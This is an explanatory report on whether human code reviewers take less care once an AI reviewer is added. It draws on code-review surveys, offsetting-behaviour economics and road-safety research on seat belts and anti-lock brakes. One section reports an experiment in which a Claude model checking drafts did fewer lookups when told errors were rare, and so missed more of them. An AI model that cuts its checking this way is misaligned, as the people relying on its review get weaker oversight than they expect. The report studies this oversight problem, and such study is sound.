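# Do human reviewers relax when an automated AI reviewer is added?

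## How an AI reviewer joins human review, and what relaxing would cost

In code review, a second person reads a change to a piece of software before the change takes effect. Over the past two years, many software teams have added an AI reviewer. This automated system, usually built on a large language model, examines the same change and comments on it or approves it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational company in July and August 2026 and found that 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on a change they were reviewing.

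An AI reviewer can catch errors that a human reviewer misses, but the human may read the code less closely knowing that the AI has read it or soon will. Any errors the human misses as a result offset the benefit of adding the AI. In the worst case, the two together do worse than the human did alone. The same concern arises wherever software starts to check work that people already check, such as when a program reads mammograms alongside a radiologist. Code review is convenient for studying this problem because nearly every step leaves a record.

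### From pull request to merge

Formal review began with Michael Fagan's code inspections at IBM in 1976. These had six stages (planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up), and according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), they could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Teams now use a much lighter process. A developer writes a change and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add that change to the main codebase. The developer or a routing tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The developer then answers and revises, sometimes over several rounds.

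At the end, the reviewer records a decision. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the options are "comment" (general feedback with no verdict), "approve" and "request changes". Administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone may merge the pull request into the main codebase. An approval needs no written comment, and without one the record doesn't show whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or ten seconds.

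### Where the AI reviewer stands

The AI reviewer usually goes first, and the human reviewer sees its comments. Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, works this way by default. A developer requests its review as they would a colleague's, and comments usually arrive in under 30 seconds, each labeled high, medium or low severity. GitHub files the result as a "comment" review, so it does not count toward the required approvals. Human reviewers who open the pull request afterwards see these comments beside the code, which may affect where they look.

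The AI can also check after the person has finished. Of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they use AI in review, 34% have it verify that the author dealt with earlier comments. An AI reviewer that comes last cannot steer the person's reading, but the person may read less carefully if they know another check is coming.

The AI reviewer can instead act as a gate and approve changes by itself. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off unless an administrator turns it on, that counts Copilot's approval toward the required number. Cloudflare's system, which runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers under a coordinating one, approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a similar scheme for the maintainers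 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Meta's gate, RADAR, is the best documented of these. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A change must first pass eligibility rules, and then a statistical model must score it as low-risk. A language model then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. It accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10; a single risk signal sends the change to a person. Some changes written by people may then merge at once and get a human review later, and others need no human review. When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta's engineers reverted (undid) the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, but this is weak evidence of review quality because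 RADAR selects changes for being safe in the first place.

When a gate clears a change with no human review, the human check has been removed by policy. The resulting drop in human review doesn't show that reviewers have become less diligent.

### Effort, residual detection and joint detection

"Do reviewers relax?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ.

Whether human reviewers relax can be a question about effort, such as whether the person spends less time, writes fewer comments or skips more changes. It can also be about residual detection, the share of the errors missed by the AI reviewer that the person catches. Or it can be about joint detection, the share of all errors that the person and the AI reviewer catch between them, and whether that share drops below what the person caught alone. Effort is by far the easiest to measure, but an organisation ultimately cares about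 joint detection. Effort affects joint detection through residual detection.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks one company over 28 months. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human effort per change therefore fell, yet the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. These figures don't show how many of the AI's misses the remaining human reviewers caught, and many defects never lead to a revert. A heavier workload could also explain the fall in effort, since the number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half.

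In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal model from practitioners' blog posts and forum threads. They make a related distinction between review depth (how much attention a reviewer gives a change) and review effectiveness (how well the review catches problems). In their model, effectiveness depends on skill as well as depth, and a reviewer with good tools may find as many problems in less time.

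### The arithmetic of relaxing

Let *h* be the share of errors that a person catches working alone, *a* the share that the AI reviewer catches, and *m* the person's residual detection. Suppose too that the person keeps every valid finding the AI reports. Then the AI contributes *a*, the person contributes a fraction *m* of what is left, and

joint detection = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

Suppose *h* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. The value for *h* is round but plausible, since *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) cites earlier work for the claim that peer review routinely catches around 60% of defects. Out of 100 errors, the AI reviewer finds 50. If the person reads as carefully as before, and the AI's misses are no harder for people to catch than other errors, then *m* is also 0.6. The person finds 30 of the remaining 50, so the pair catches 80,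 which is 20 more than the person would catch alone.

Now let the person ease off until *m* is 0.4. The person finds 20 of the 50 and the pair catches 70. Half of the expected gain has disappeared. That fraction is the offset, the share of a safeguard's expected gain that is lost because people take less care:

offset = (expected joint detection − actual joint detection) / (expected joint detection − *h*)

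| Residual detection (*m*) | Errors caught out of 100 | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (care unchanged) | 80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 70 | one half |
| 0.2 | 60 | the whole gain |
| 0 (person stops checking) | 50 | one and a half times the gain |

The break-even point, where the pair does exactly as well as the person alone, comes from setting joint detection equal to *h* and solving for *m*:

*m*\* = (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

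With these numbers, the break-even rate is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The person's detection rate on errors the AI misses has to fall by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, before the AI reviewer does net harm. A weaker AI reviewer leaves much less room. With *a* = 0.3, the break-even rate rises to about 0.43, so losing a bit more than a quarter of the person's detection rate cancels the AI's benefit. Mediocre AI reviewers are therefore the greater concern, at least if people trust them as much as good ones.

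When *a* is larger than *h*, the break-even is negative. Residual detection cannot go below zero, so even a person who stops checking altogether cannot pull joint detection below *h*. This can happen in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. The best one caught 71.9% of them in its top five comments, the original human reviewers had caught 50%, and the two sets of findings together covered 82.1%. If the person stopped reading, the pair would still catch 71.9%, but the team would lose 10 of the 32 percentage points it could have gained, an offset of about a third. With a strong AI reviewer, then, checking whether the pair does worse than a person alone is no longer informative, and residual detection is the measure left to watch.

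Two caveats apply. First, *a* depends on the code being reviewed as well as on the AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues saw performance drop by up to 25.5% on a company's private repositories, where more of the bugs require knowledge of the wider project. Second, people may dismiss some of the AI's valid findings. If reviewers in the worked example dismiss a fifth of them, joint detection falls from 80% to 70%, the same loss as when *m* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though they read the code as carefully as before.

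### What the formula leaves out

The 80% figure depended on the AI's misses being no harder for people to catch than other errors, but often they will be harder. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which is why the human figure is exactly 50%. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs people had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so the two tended to miss the same bugs. The joint figure implies that *m* is about 0.36. These AI reviewers can't have made people less careful, because the researchers ran them on the old changes afterwards, yet comparing *m* with *h* = 0.5 would suggest that people had relaxed. The right comparison for *m* is the share of the AI's misses that attentive people catch, which has to be measured by having people review without seeing the AI's output.

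Human and AI reviewers can also overlap very little in what they catch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares their reviews of *agent instruction files*, which tell AI coding tools how to behave in a given project. In 109 of the 139 cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers mostly checked form, such as broken references, while people noticed missing content or questioned whether a rule should exist at all. If human reviewers relax on work like that, far more problems will be missed than the independent case would suggest. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a concern about a different kind of overlap: if one model writes a change and another approves it, how much independent evidence is left?

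Some errors also do more harm than others, but the formula counts a confusing variable name and a security hole as one each. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers did better than the AI at maintainability problems and worse at severe bugs. The same fall in *m* could therefore do little harm in one team and a lot in another, depending on which errors the reviewers stop catching. Weighting each error by the harm it does would fix this, provided somebody knows how harmful each one is.

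The formula leaves out false alarms, but a wrong comment from an AI reviewer still takes time to dismiss. Of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. Time spent on wrong comments may come out of reading the rest of the change, in which case *m* falls even though the person works just as hard as before.

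The formula gives shares of errors, but AI has also changed the total number. If a team produces twice as much code with the same density of errors, catching 80% of them lets through as many errors as catching 60% did before.

Review has benefits besides finding errors, including knowledge transfer, team awareness, shared ownership of the code and a record of why decisions were made (*Code Review as Decision-Making*, 2025). Some researchers think these are the main benefits. *The End of Code Review*, which argues that coding agents can take over inspection from people, cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there do not find bugs, meaning deep errors of logic. If that is right, *h* for serious defects is already low and people have little detection to lose, but they can still lose the other benefits. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review now feels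 less like mentoring than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed.

### When less effort is the right response

In the worked example, the person working alone caught 60 errors. If misses are independent, the AI reviewer also catches 30 of those. Once the AI reviewer is in place, the person's effort spent finding those 30 adds nothing to joint detection, so a reviewer who could drop exactly that effort would save time without letting more errors through. A reviewer who expects fewer errors to remain also has an economic reason to spend less time looking.

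Some organisations deliberately reduce or redirect human review. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team at Anthropic that tries to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Adams and colleagues present RADAR as a way to move scarce human attention toward riskier changes. Among the developers who answered Newman and colleagues on this point, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

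A reviewer rarely knows in advance which errors the machine will catch. If reviewers move effort from formatting to design, *m* probably stays the same or rises, but if they cut effort across the board, it falls. The two can look identical in minutes spent or comments written. Both may be happening at once. In the same survey, 47% said that they now more often review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said less often. Few people would describe a deliberate shift of effort that way, though heavier workloads could explain the answer as well as trust in the machine could.

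## Why a reviewer might rationally do less

Developers who now review less thoroughly than they would like may be responding to their incentives. Reading code takes time, and once another checker is in place, an hour of reading prevents fewer errors. A reviewer can therefore rationally do less without being lazy or trusting the other checker too much. Economists worked out this logic for car safety in the 1970s and call the result offsetting behaviour.

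### Choosing how much care to take

Let *e* be the care a person takes, *c*(*e*) what that care costs, *p*(*e*) the chance that something goes wrong anyway, and *L* the loss to that person if it does. More care costs more and makes a loss less likely, but each further step is a slightly worse bargain than the one before. Now add a safeguard that prevents a share *s* of the losses that would otherwise occur. The person picks the *e* that minimises

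*c*(*e*) + *p*(*e*)(1 − *s*)*L*

At the minimum, a little more care costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition:

*c*′(*e*) = −*p*′(*e*)(1 − *s*)*L*

The left side is the cost of one more unit of care, and the right side is the expected loss it avoids. A larger *s* shrinks the right side and leaves the left side alone, so the person stops sooner. Differentiating the condition with respect to *s* gives the response:

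d*e*/d*s* = *p*′(*e*)*L* / [*c*″(*e*) + (1 − *s*)*L p*″(*e*)]

The numerator is negative because care lowers the chance of a loss, and the denominator is positive at the minimum. So anyone who was already taking some care takes less as protection rises.

Suppose a code change contains one serious error, and let *e* be the chance that the reviewer catches it, so that *p*(*e*) = 1 − *e*. Suppose also that reaching a given *e* takes 50*e*² minutes of reading, and that an escaped error later causes the reviewer 60 minutes of trouble. The condition becomes 100*e* = 60(1 − *s*). Without an AI reviewer, *e* is 0.6, as in the earlier worked example. An AI reviewer that catches half of all errors (*s* = 0.5) lowers *e* to 0.3.

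| | Chance the person catches the error | Minutes of reading | Chance the error escapes both | Reviewer's total expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 0.6 | 18 | 0.40 | 42 |
| AI reviewer, care unchanged | 0.6 | 18 | 0.20 | 30 |
| AI reviewer, care chosen again | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 25.5 |

Joint detection rises from 60% to 65% instead of 80%, so the reviewer's doing less offsets three quarters of the potential gain. The reviewer is still much better off, mostly because they save 13.5 minutes of reading.

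The reviewer acts on a belief about *s* that may be wrong. A reviewer who thinks the AI catches 50% of errors when it catches 30% will still choose *e* = 0.3. Together they will then catch only 51%, which is less than the reviewer would catch without the AI.

### When the offset is complete

Even a reviewer with accurate beliefs can cancel the gain from adding an AI reviewer. If the AI in this example catches only 20% of errors, the person chooses *e* = 0.48 and the pair catches 58.4%, slightly less than the 60% the person caught alone. With these curves, adding any AI reviewer that catches less than a third of errors means the pair catches fewer errors than the person would alone.

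Other curves give other answers. Suppose that each minute of reading finds the same fraction of the errors still left, as in a random search, and that each minute costs the same amount *k*. Measured in suitable units of time, *p*(*e*) is then exp(−*e*) and *c*(*e*) is *ke*, and the first-order condition reduces to

*p*(*e*)(1 − *s*) = *k*/*L*

The left side is the share of errors that escape both checkers, and *s* doesn't appear on the right. The reviewer reads less, until exactly as many errors escape as before. If 40% of errors escaped without the AI reviewer, 40% escape with it. A better AI reduces the number of escaped errors only when it catches more than 60% by itself and the person has stopped reading altogether.

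Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, expressed this dependence as one parameter, a coefficient of diminishing returns to care, and derived the conditions under which people reduce their own care enough to more than cancel a safeguard's benefit. In that model, stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger.

### Peltzman's trade-off and Wilde's thermostat

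The economist Sam Peltzman applied this kind of reasoning to car safety rules in 1975. In his account, as reviewed in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Safety devices make each unit of intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it, though the theory doesn't predict how much more. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, Peltzman says that critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response but argue about its size in specific cases.

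The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people compare the risk they perceive with a target level and adjust their behaviour until the two match. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on this target. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat, where only a new setting permanently changes the average temperature. If the theory held for code review, adding an AI reviewer of any quality would not change the rate of escaped errors unless it also changed how many errors human reviewers were willing to let through.

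The random-search example also behaves this way, with *k*/*L* as the target, but only for one pair of curves and only up to a limit. In Wilde's theory, complete compensation is the general rule, and most objections are to that generality. According to Vrolix, critics say the theory doesn't explain how people set their targets or how to measure them. Without an independent measure, a researcher can call any observed accident rate the target. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report a simulator study that supports the theory but concede that such modelling has produced few testable hypotheses.

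The feedback is also implausible. Drivers can't sense the national accident rate the way a thermostat senses room temperature, and serious crashes are too rare in one person's life to show how much risk that person is taking. Code reviewers have much the same problem, since a bug they miss may surface months later in another team's work.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes compensation, a pattern in what people do, from homeostasis, a proposed mental mechanism behind it. Evidence of compensation is therefore not in itself evidence of homeostasis. The study found at most partial compensation.

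### Hedlund's conditions, applied to a code reviewer

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as people using up added safety by taking more risks. Vrolix summarises the four conditions he proposed for it: people must notice the safeguard, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so.

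Reviewers will almost certainly notice an AI reviewer whose comments appear beside the code. In a shadow run, the AI reviewer works without showing its output, so reviewers wouldn't know about it unless someone had told them. If they didn't know and still took less care, something other than the AI reviewer would have to explain it.

The second condition depends on what the AI reviewer checks. If it flags only formatting, a person looking for design flaws has no reason to look less hard. Vrolix also cites the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, who expects people to adapt more to measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than to measures that make them less harmful, such as airbags. By that reasoning, reviewers would relax more in response to an AI reviewer, which helps prevent bad releases, than to a tool that quickly undoes them.

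A reviewer might do less on one change to save time for other work, especially when workloads are rising, as they did at the company that He and colleagues tracked.

Reviewers also have plenty of room to change their behaviour. Drivers face speed limits and the occasional police car, but a reviewer can approve a change after a glance, without comment. Reviewers have less room if their team makes them answer specific written questions. Ordinary code review meets all four conditions, so we should expect some compensation, but we can't tell from the conditions how much.

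### Who bears the loss

Unlike a speeding driver, who risks being in the crash, a reviewer who approves a faulty change leaves most of the damage to customers and the rest of the company. The reviewer loses some reputation and perhaps an afternoon to repair work, so the *L* in their calculation is only a fraction of the full loss. Economists call this moral hazard: one party has the incentive and the ability to shift losses onto another, usually because the other party can't observe how much care the first one takes.

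Because of moral hazard, a safeguard can benefit a reviewer and still leave the employer worse off. A driver who understood a new device and bore the whole loss could not end up worse off in expectation, because they could still drive exactly as before. A reviewer's employer has no such guarantee, because the reviewer decides how carefully to read but bears only part of the loss. Suppose the company loses 600 minutes to each escaped error, of which the reviewer bears 60. With the weak AI reviewer that catches 20% of errors, the reviewer's expected loss falls from 42 minutes to about 36, while the company's, including reading time, rises from 258 minutes to 261.

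The employer could respond by making reviewers bear more of the loss, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. Keeping *e* at 0.6 in the example requires the reviewer's own stake to be 60/(1 − *s*) minutes, which is 120 if the AI reviewer catches half of all errors, 600 if it catches 90% and 6,000 if it catches 99%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves. Checking output that is almost always right still takes effort but almost never finds an error. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains in plain terms. The paper proposes auditing as the remedy.

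Average effort can also fall without any individual reviewer putting in less effort. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, where a reviewer can decline a paper, accept it and shirk, or accept it and work. In the model, better AI makes shirking more rewarding. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious reviewers who used to decline accept and shirk instead, so more people review but the average review is worse. The same could happen in a software team if developers who used to decline reviews of unfamiliar code now accept them and rely on the AI's comments.

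### Why an employer might prefer a worse AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled the employer's side. An employer needs someone to choose among several projects but doesn't know which is which. One project is best for the employer and is worth *B* to the employer and β*b* to the human employee. Another is best for the employee and is worth *b* to the employee and α*B* to the employer. Both α and β are at most 1. Some projects are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly.

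The employee can exert effort *e*, at a cost *g*(*e*), and learns the payoffs with probability *e*. The AI learns them with probability *E* at no extra cost and always recommends the employer's favourite option. Whoever makes the decision follows the other's recommendation if they haven't learned the payoffs.

If the AI has the authority to decide, the employee's effort matters only when the AI fails, and the first-order condition is (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), as in the care model but with *E* in place of *s*. If the employee has the authority, the condition is (1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*). Effort falls as the AI improves in both cases, but it falls less when the employee decides, because the employee then has a reason to avoid ending up with the AI's choice.

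In code review, a reviewer who wants an error caught probably doesn't mind who catches it, so β is probably close to 1 and the two conditions are nearly the same. If so, leaving the final approval with a person would do little by itself to keep that person reading the code.

With a simple cost function and the AI in charge, the employer's payoff as a share of *B* is *E* + α(1 − *E*)². Joint detection in the 50*e*² example follows the same formula, with 0.6 in place of α. If α is 0.8, the employer gets 0.80 with no AI, but only 0.70 with an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time for the employer to gain from using it. An employer who can't reach that level may prefer a deliberately less reliable AI. If the human has authority, the employer may even prefer a biased AI that employees will work to avoid. Athey and colleagues call these "unreliable" and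 "antagonistic" AI.

The employer always wants a better AI if human effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the employee's interests are far enough from the employer's. A near-perfect AI should take over the decision. Whether a worse AI is ever the better choice in practice is therefore an empirical question.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The first 12 were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a near-perfect AI, a "good" AI (about 85% accurate), a "bad" AI (about 75% accurate), or no AI, and told those with an AI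 how accurate it was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | Bad AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the good AI spent much less time than recruiters with the bad one, as the theory predicts, but not significantly less than recruiters with no AI. Most of the gap between the good-AI and bad-AI groups arose because the bad AI slowed people down, and they may have spent some of the extra ten seconds puzzling over doubtful advice. The groups did not differ significantly on the other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application.

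The accuracy result is weaker. The one-point difference between the good and bad AI in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference approaches significance only on a ten-point score that also counts the recruiter's confidence (*p* of 0.05 or 0.06). The good AI also did not make recruiters worse than they were alone, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes the result that way.

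The averages also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters still caught the AI's mistakes. With the good AI, recruiters must have overruled about half of its wrong recommendations. With the bad AI, the same arithmetic gives about 95%. A higher rate with the bad AI fits the theory, but 95% is suspiciously high for people who got 72% right unaided.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the good AI scored about ten points lower than the AI would have alone. The mistake that lowered their scores was overruling good advice, which closer attention might not have prevented. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed only slightly ("very well" against "well", 85% against 75%). He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort.

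### Tests since then

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) pose a larger challenge to the "worse AI" advice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid online participants to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's probability estimate. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced the quality of their own judgement. For every case left to a person, showing the AI's full estimate worked best, so the employer had nothing to gain by making it less precise. Participants also gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest.

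*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the care model on AI reviewers, which allows tight control but isn't direct evidence about people. The experimenters gave a Claude model an error rate for the drafts it was checking and counted how many figures it looked up. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher. When the stated rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and that drop accounted for all the extra errors it missed.

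However, 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine, and the switch came somewhere between a 2% and a 5% error rate. If people behave similarly, their average reading time is a poor guide to how carefully they review. An average of five minutes per change could mean that reviewers skim everything, or that they read half the changes properly and approve the other half unread.

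## What studies of cars, helmets and medicine found about risk compensation

Researchers have argued for fifty years about whether drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risks, so there is far more evidence about roads than about code review. Most of these studies try to estimate how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost this way. That requires knowing how much the safeguard would have helped if nobody had changed their behaviour. No one can observe this, and much of the dispute is about how to estimate it.

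### Peltzman's missing benefit

From the mid-1960s, US rules required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. To measure the rules' effect, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from the years before them. Vrolix lists the model's variables as alcohol, youth, speed, the cost of an accident, income and a time trend. Peltzman then projected the model forward and compared the projection with actual deaths. If the rules had worked as engineers expected, actual deaths would have been well below the projection.

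Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman's most confident conclusion, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which implies that riskier driving offset about 100% of the safety benefit. Deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and crashes that damaged property had become more common, as we would expect if drivers felt safer and drove harder. A longer version, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

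The result depends on an accurate projection. If the model predicted too few deaths for the late 1960s, the rules would look useless even if drivers had not changed their behavior. Robertson (1977) rejected the assumptions, the model and the data in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Critics also reported that the model failed to predict death rates from before the rules.

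Robertson's later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), needed no forecast. It compared cars that met the federal standards with cars that didn't, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. Occupants of the regulated cars died less often per mile, which added up to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Those cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas risk compensation should have led to more. However, people who buy newer cars may drive differently from people who keep old ones, and adjusting for the car's age may not remove that difference.

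Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, stayed closer to Peltzman's method. They used data from 1947 to 1981 and added variables such as the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down* (1993) showed that such estimates depend heavily on the mathematical form of the equation, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

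Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In the Chicago Booth interview, Peltzman said that an undergraduate who submitted it today would have to redo it, but still defended the idea that people respond to safeguards. The re-estimates are consistent with a partial offset, but the claim of a complete offset has not held up.

### Seat-belt laws and the people outside the car

Most studies of seat-belt laws test for risk compensation by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. If belted drivers take more risks, these deaths should rise, and the belts can't mask the increase because they protect only people in the car.

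Several early studies of seat-belt laws found the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths that risk compensation predicts. Britain made belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers in January 1983. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, William Evans and John Graham estimated that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

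Even taken at face value, those increases offset only a small part of the gain. The United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year at the time. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives, and a 9% rise in non-occupant deaths would add 450 deaths, canceling about a sixth of the gain.

The increases may not be real, however. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected belt-use rates for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In a simple regression, higher belt use went with more deaths both outside and inside cars. Earlier researchers had read the deaths outside cars as compensation, but belts are unlikely to increase deaths inside cars, so the likely explanation for both is that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state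 only with itself over time, both associations reversed.

Cohen and Einav then isolated the changes in belt use that came from new laws. Each 1% increase in use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13%, with no significant effect on deaths among people outside the car. The estimate for non-occupants is imprecise, but by our calculation, even at the top of its 95% confidence range, extra deaths outside cars would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved inside them. In one version of the model, however, laws that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted were associated with an 8% rise in non-occupant deaths. This result disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav could not explain it.

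Their study also shows how a mistaken expectation can look like compensation. The federal government had estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. Someone who trusted the government's estimate would calculate that careless driving had offset 46% to 73% of the expected gain, but Cohen and Einav traced the gap to how the government had estimated belt use, not to careless driving. A company that believes a vendor's inflated estimate of an AI reviewer's benefit could make the same mistake and blame its human reviewers for the shortfall.

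Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, adding years in which 21 states strengthened their laws. They also used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. The stronger type of law cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the main models showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But three of the four versions that weighted states by population showed more of these deaths after a state strengthened its law, so a small offset remains possible.

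When Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory, their use rose from 16% to 77%. Lund and Zador measured speed, following distance, behaviour at amber lights and left turns across traffic there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

Two controlled experiments that Vrolix describes did find compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts, and those who first drove unbelted and then put on a belt sped up. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked people who didn't normally wear belts to wear one on a 105-kilometre motorway route. They drove faster, and a follow-up found that new wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. In both experiments, people who had been driving without belts started wearing them, so the added protection was easy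 to notice. A developer whose team has just added an AI reviewer is in a similar position, unlike one who has always worked with an AI reviewer.

The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans reviewed the evidence on belts in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Evans relates the actual change in safety to the change that engineers would expect:

actual change = (1 + *f*) × expected change

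Here *f* is the offset with its sign reversed. For compulsory belts, Evans put *f* between −0.1 and 0.2. That means drivers lose at most a tenth of the expected benefit and may gain up to a fifth more, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds them that they could crash.

### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner on a slippery road. A 1986 analysis of crashes involving cars without anti-lock brakes predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

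In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl report testing risk compensation among Munich taxi drivers, whom they randomly assigned to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes. Without random assignment, cautious and reckless drivers might have chosen different cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

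The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept their lanes less accurately and more often made someone act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions.

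This is some of the strongest evidence for a near-complete offset, but only in the number of crashes. Evans points out that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the total harm probably fell, though by less than expected. A non-significant difference also doesn't rule out a small real improvement.

Later studies found similar behaviour elsewhere. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis driving between Oslo and its airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Taxis with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. In Australian police data, cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but a 36% higher risk of running off the road, which left no overall change in crashes.

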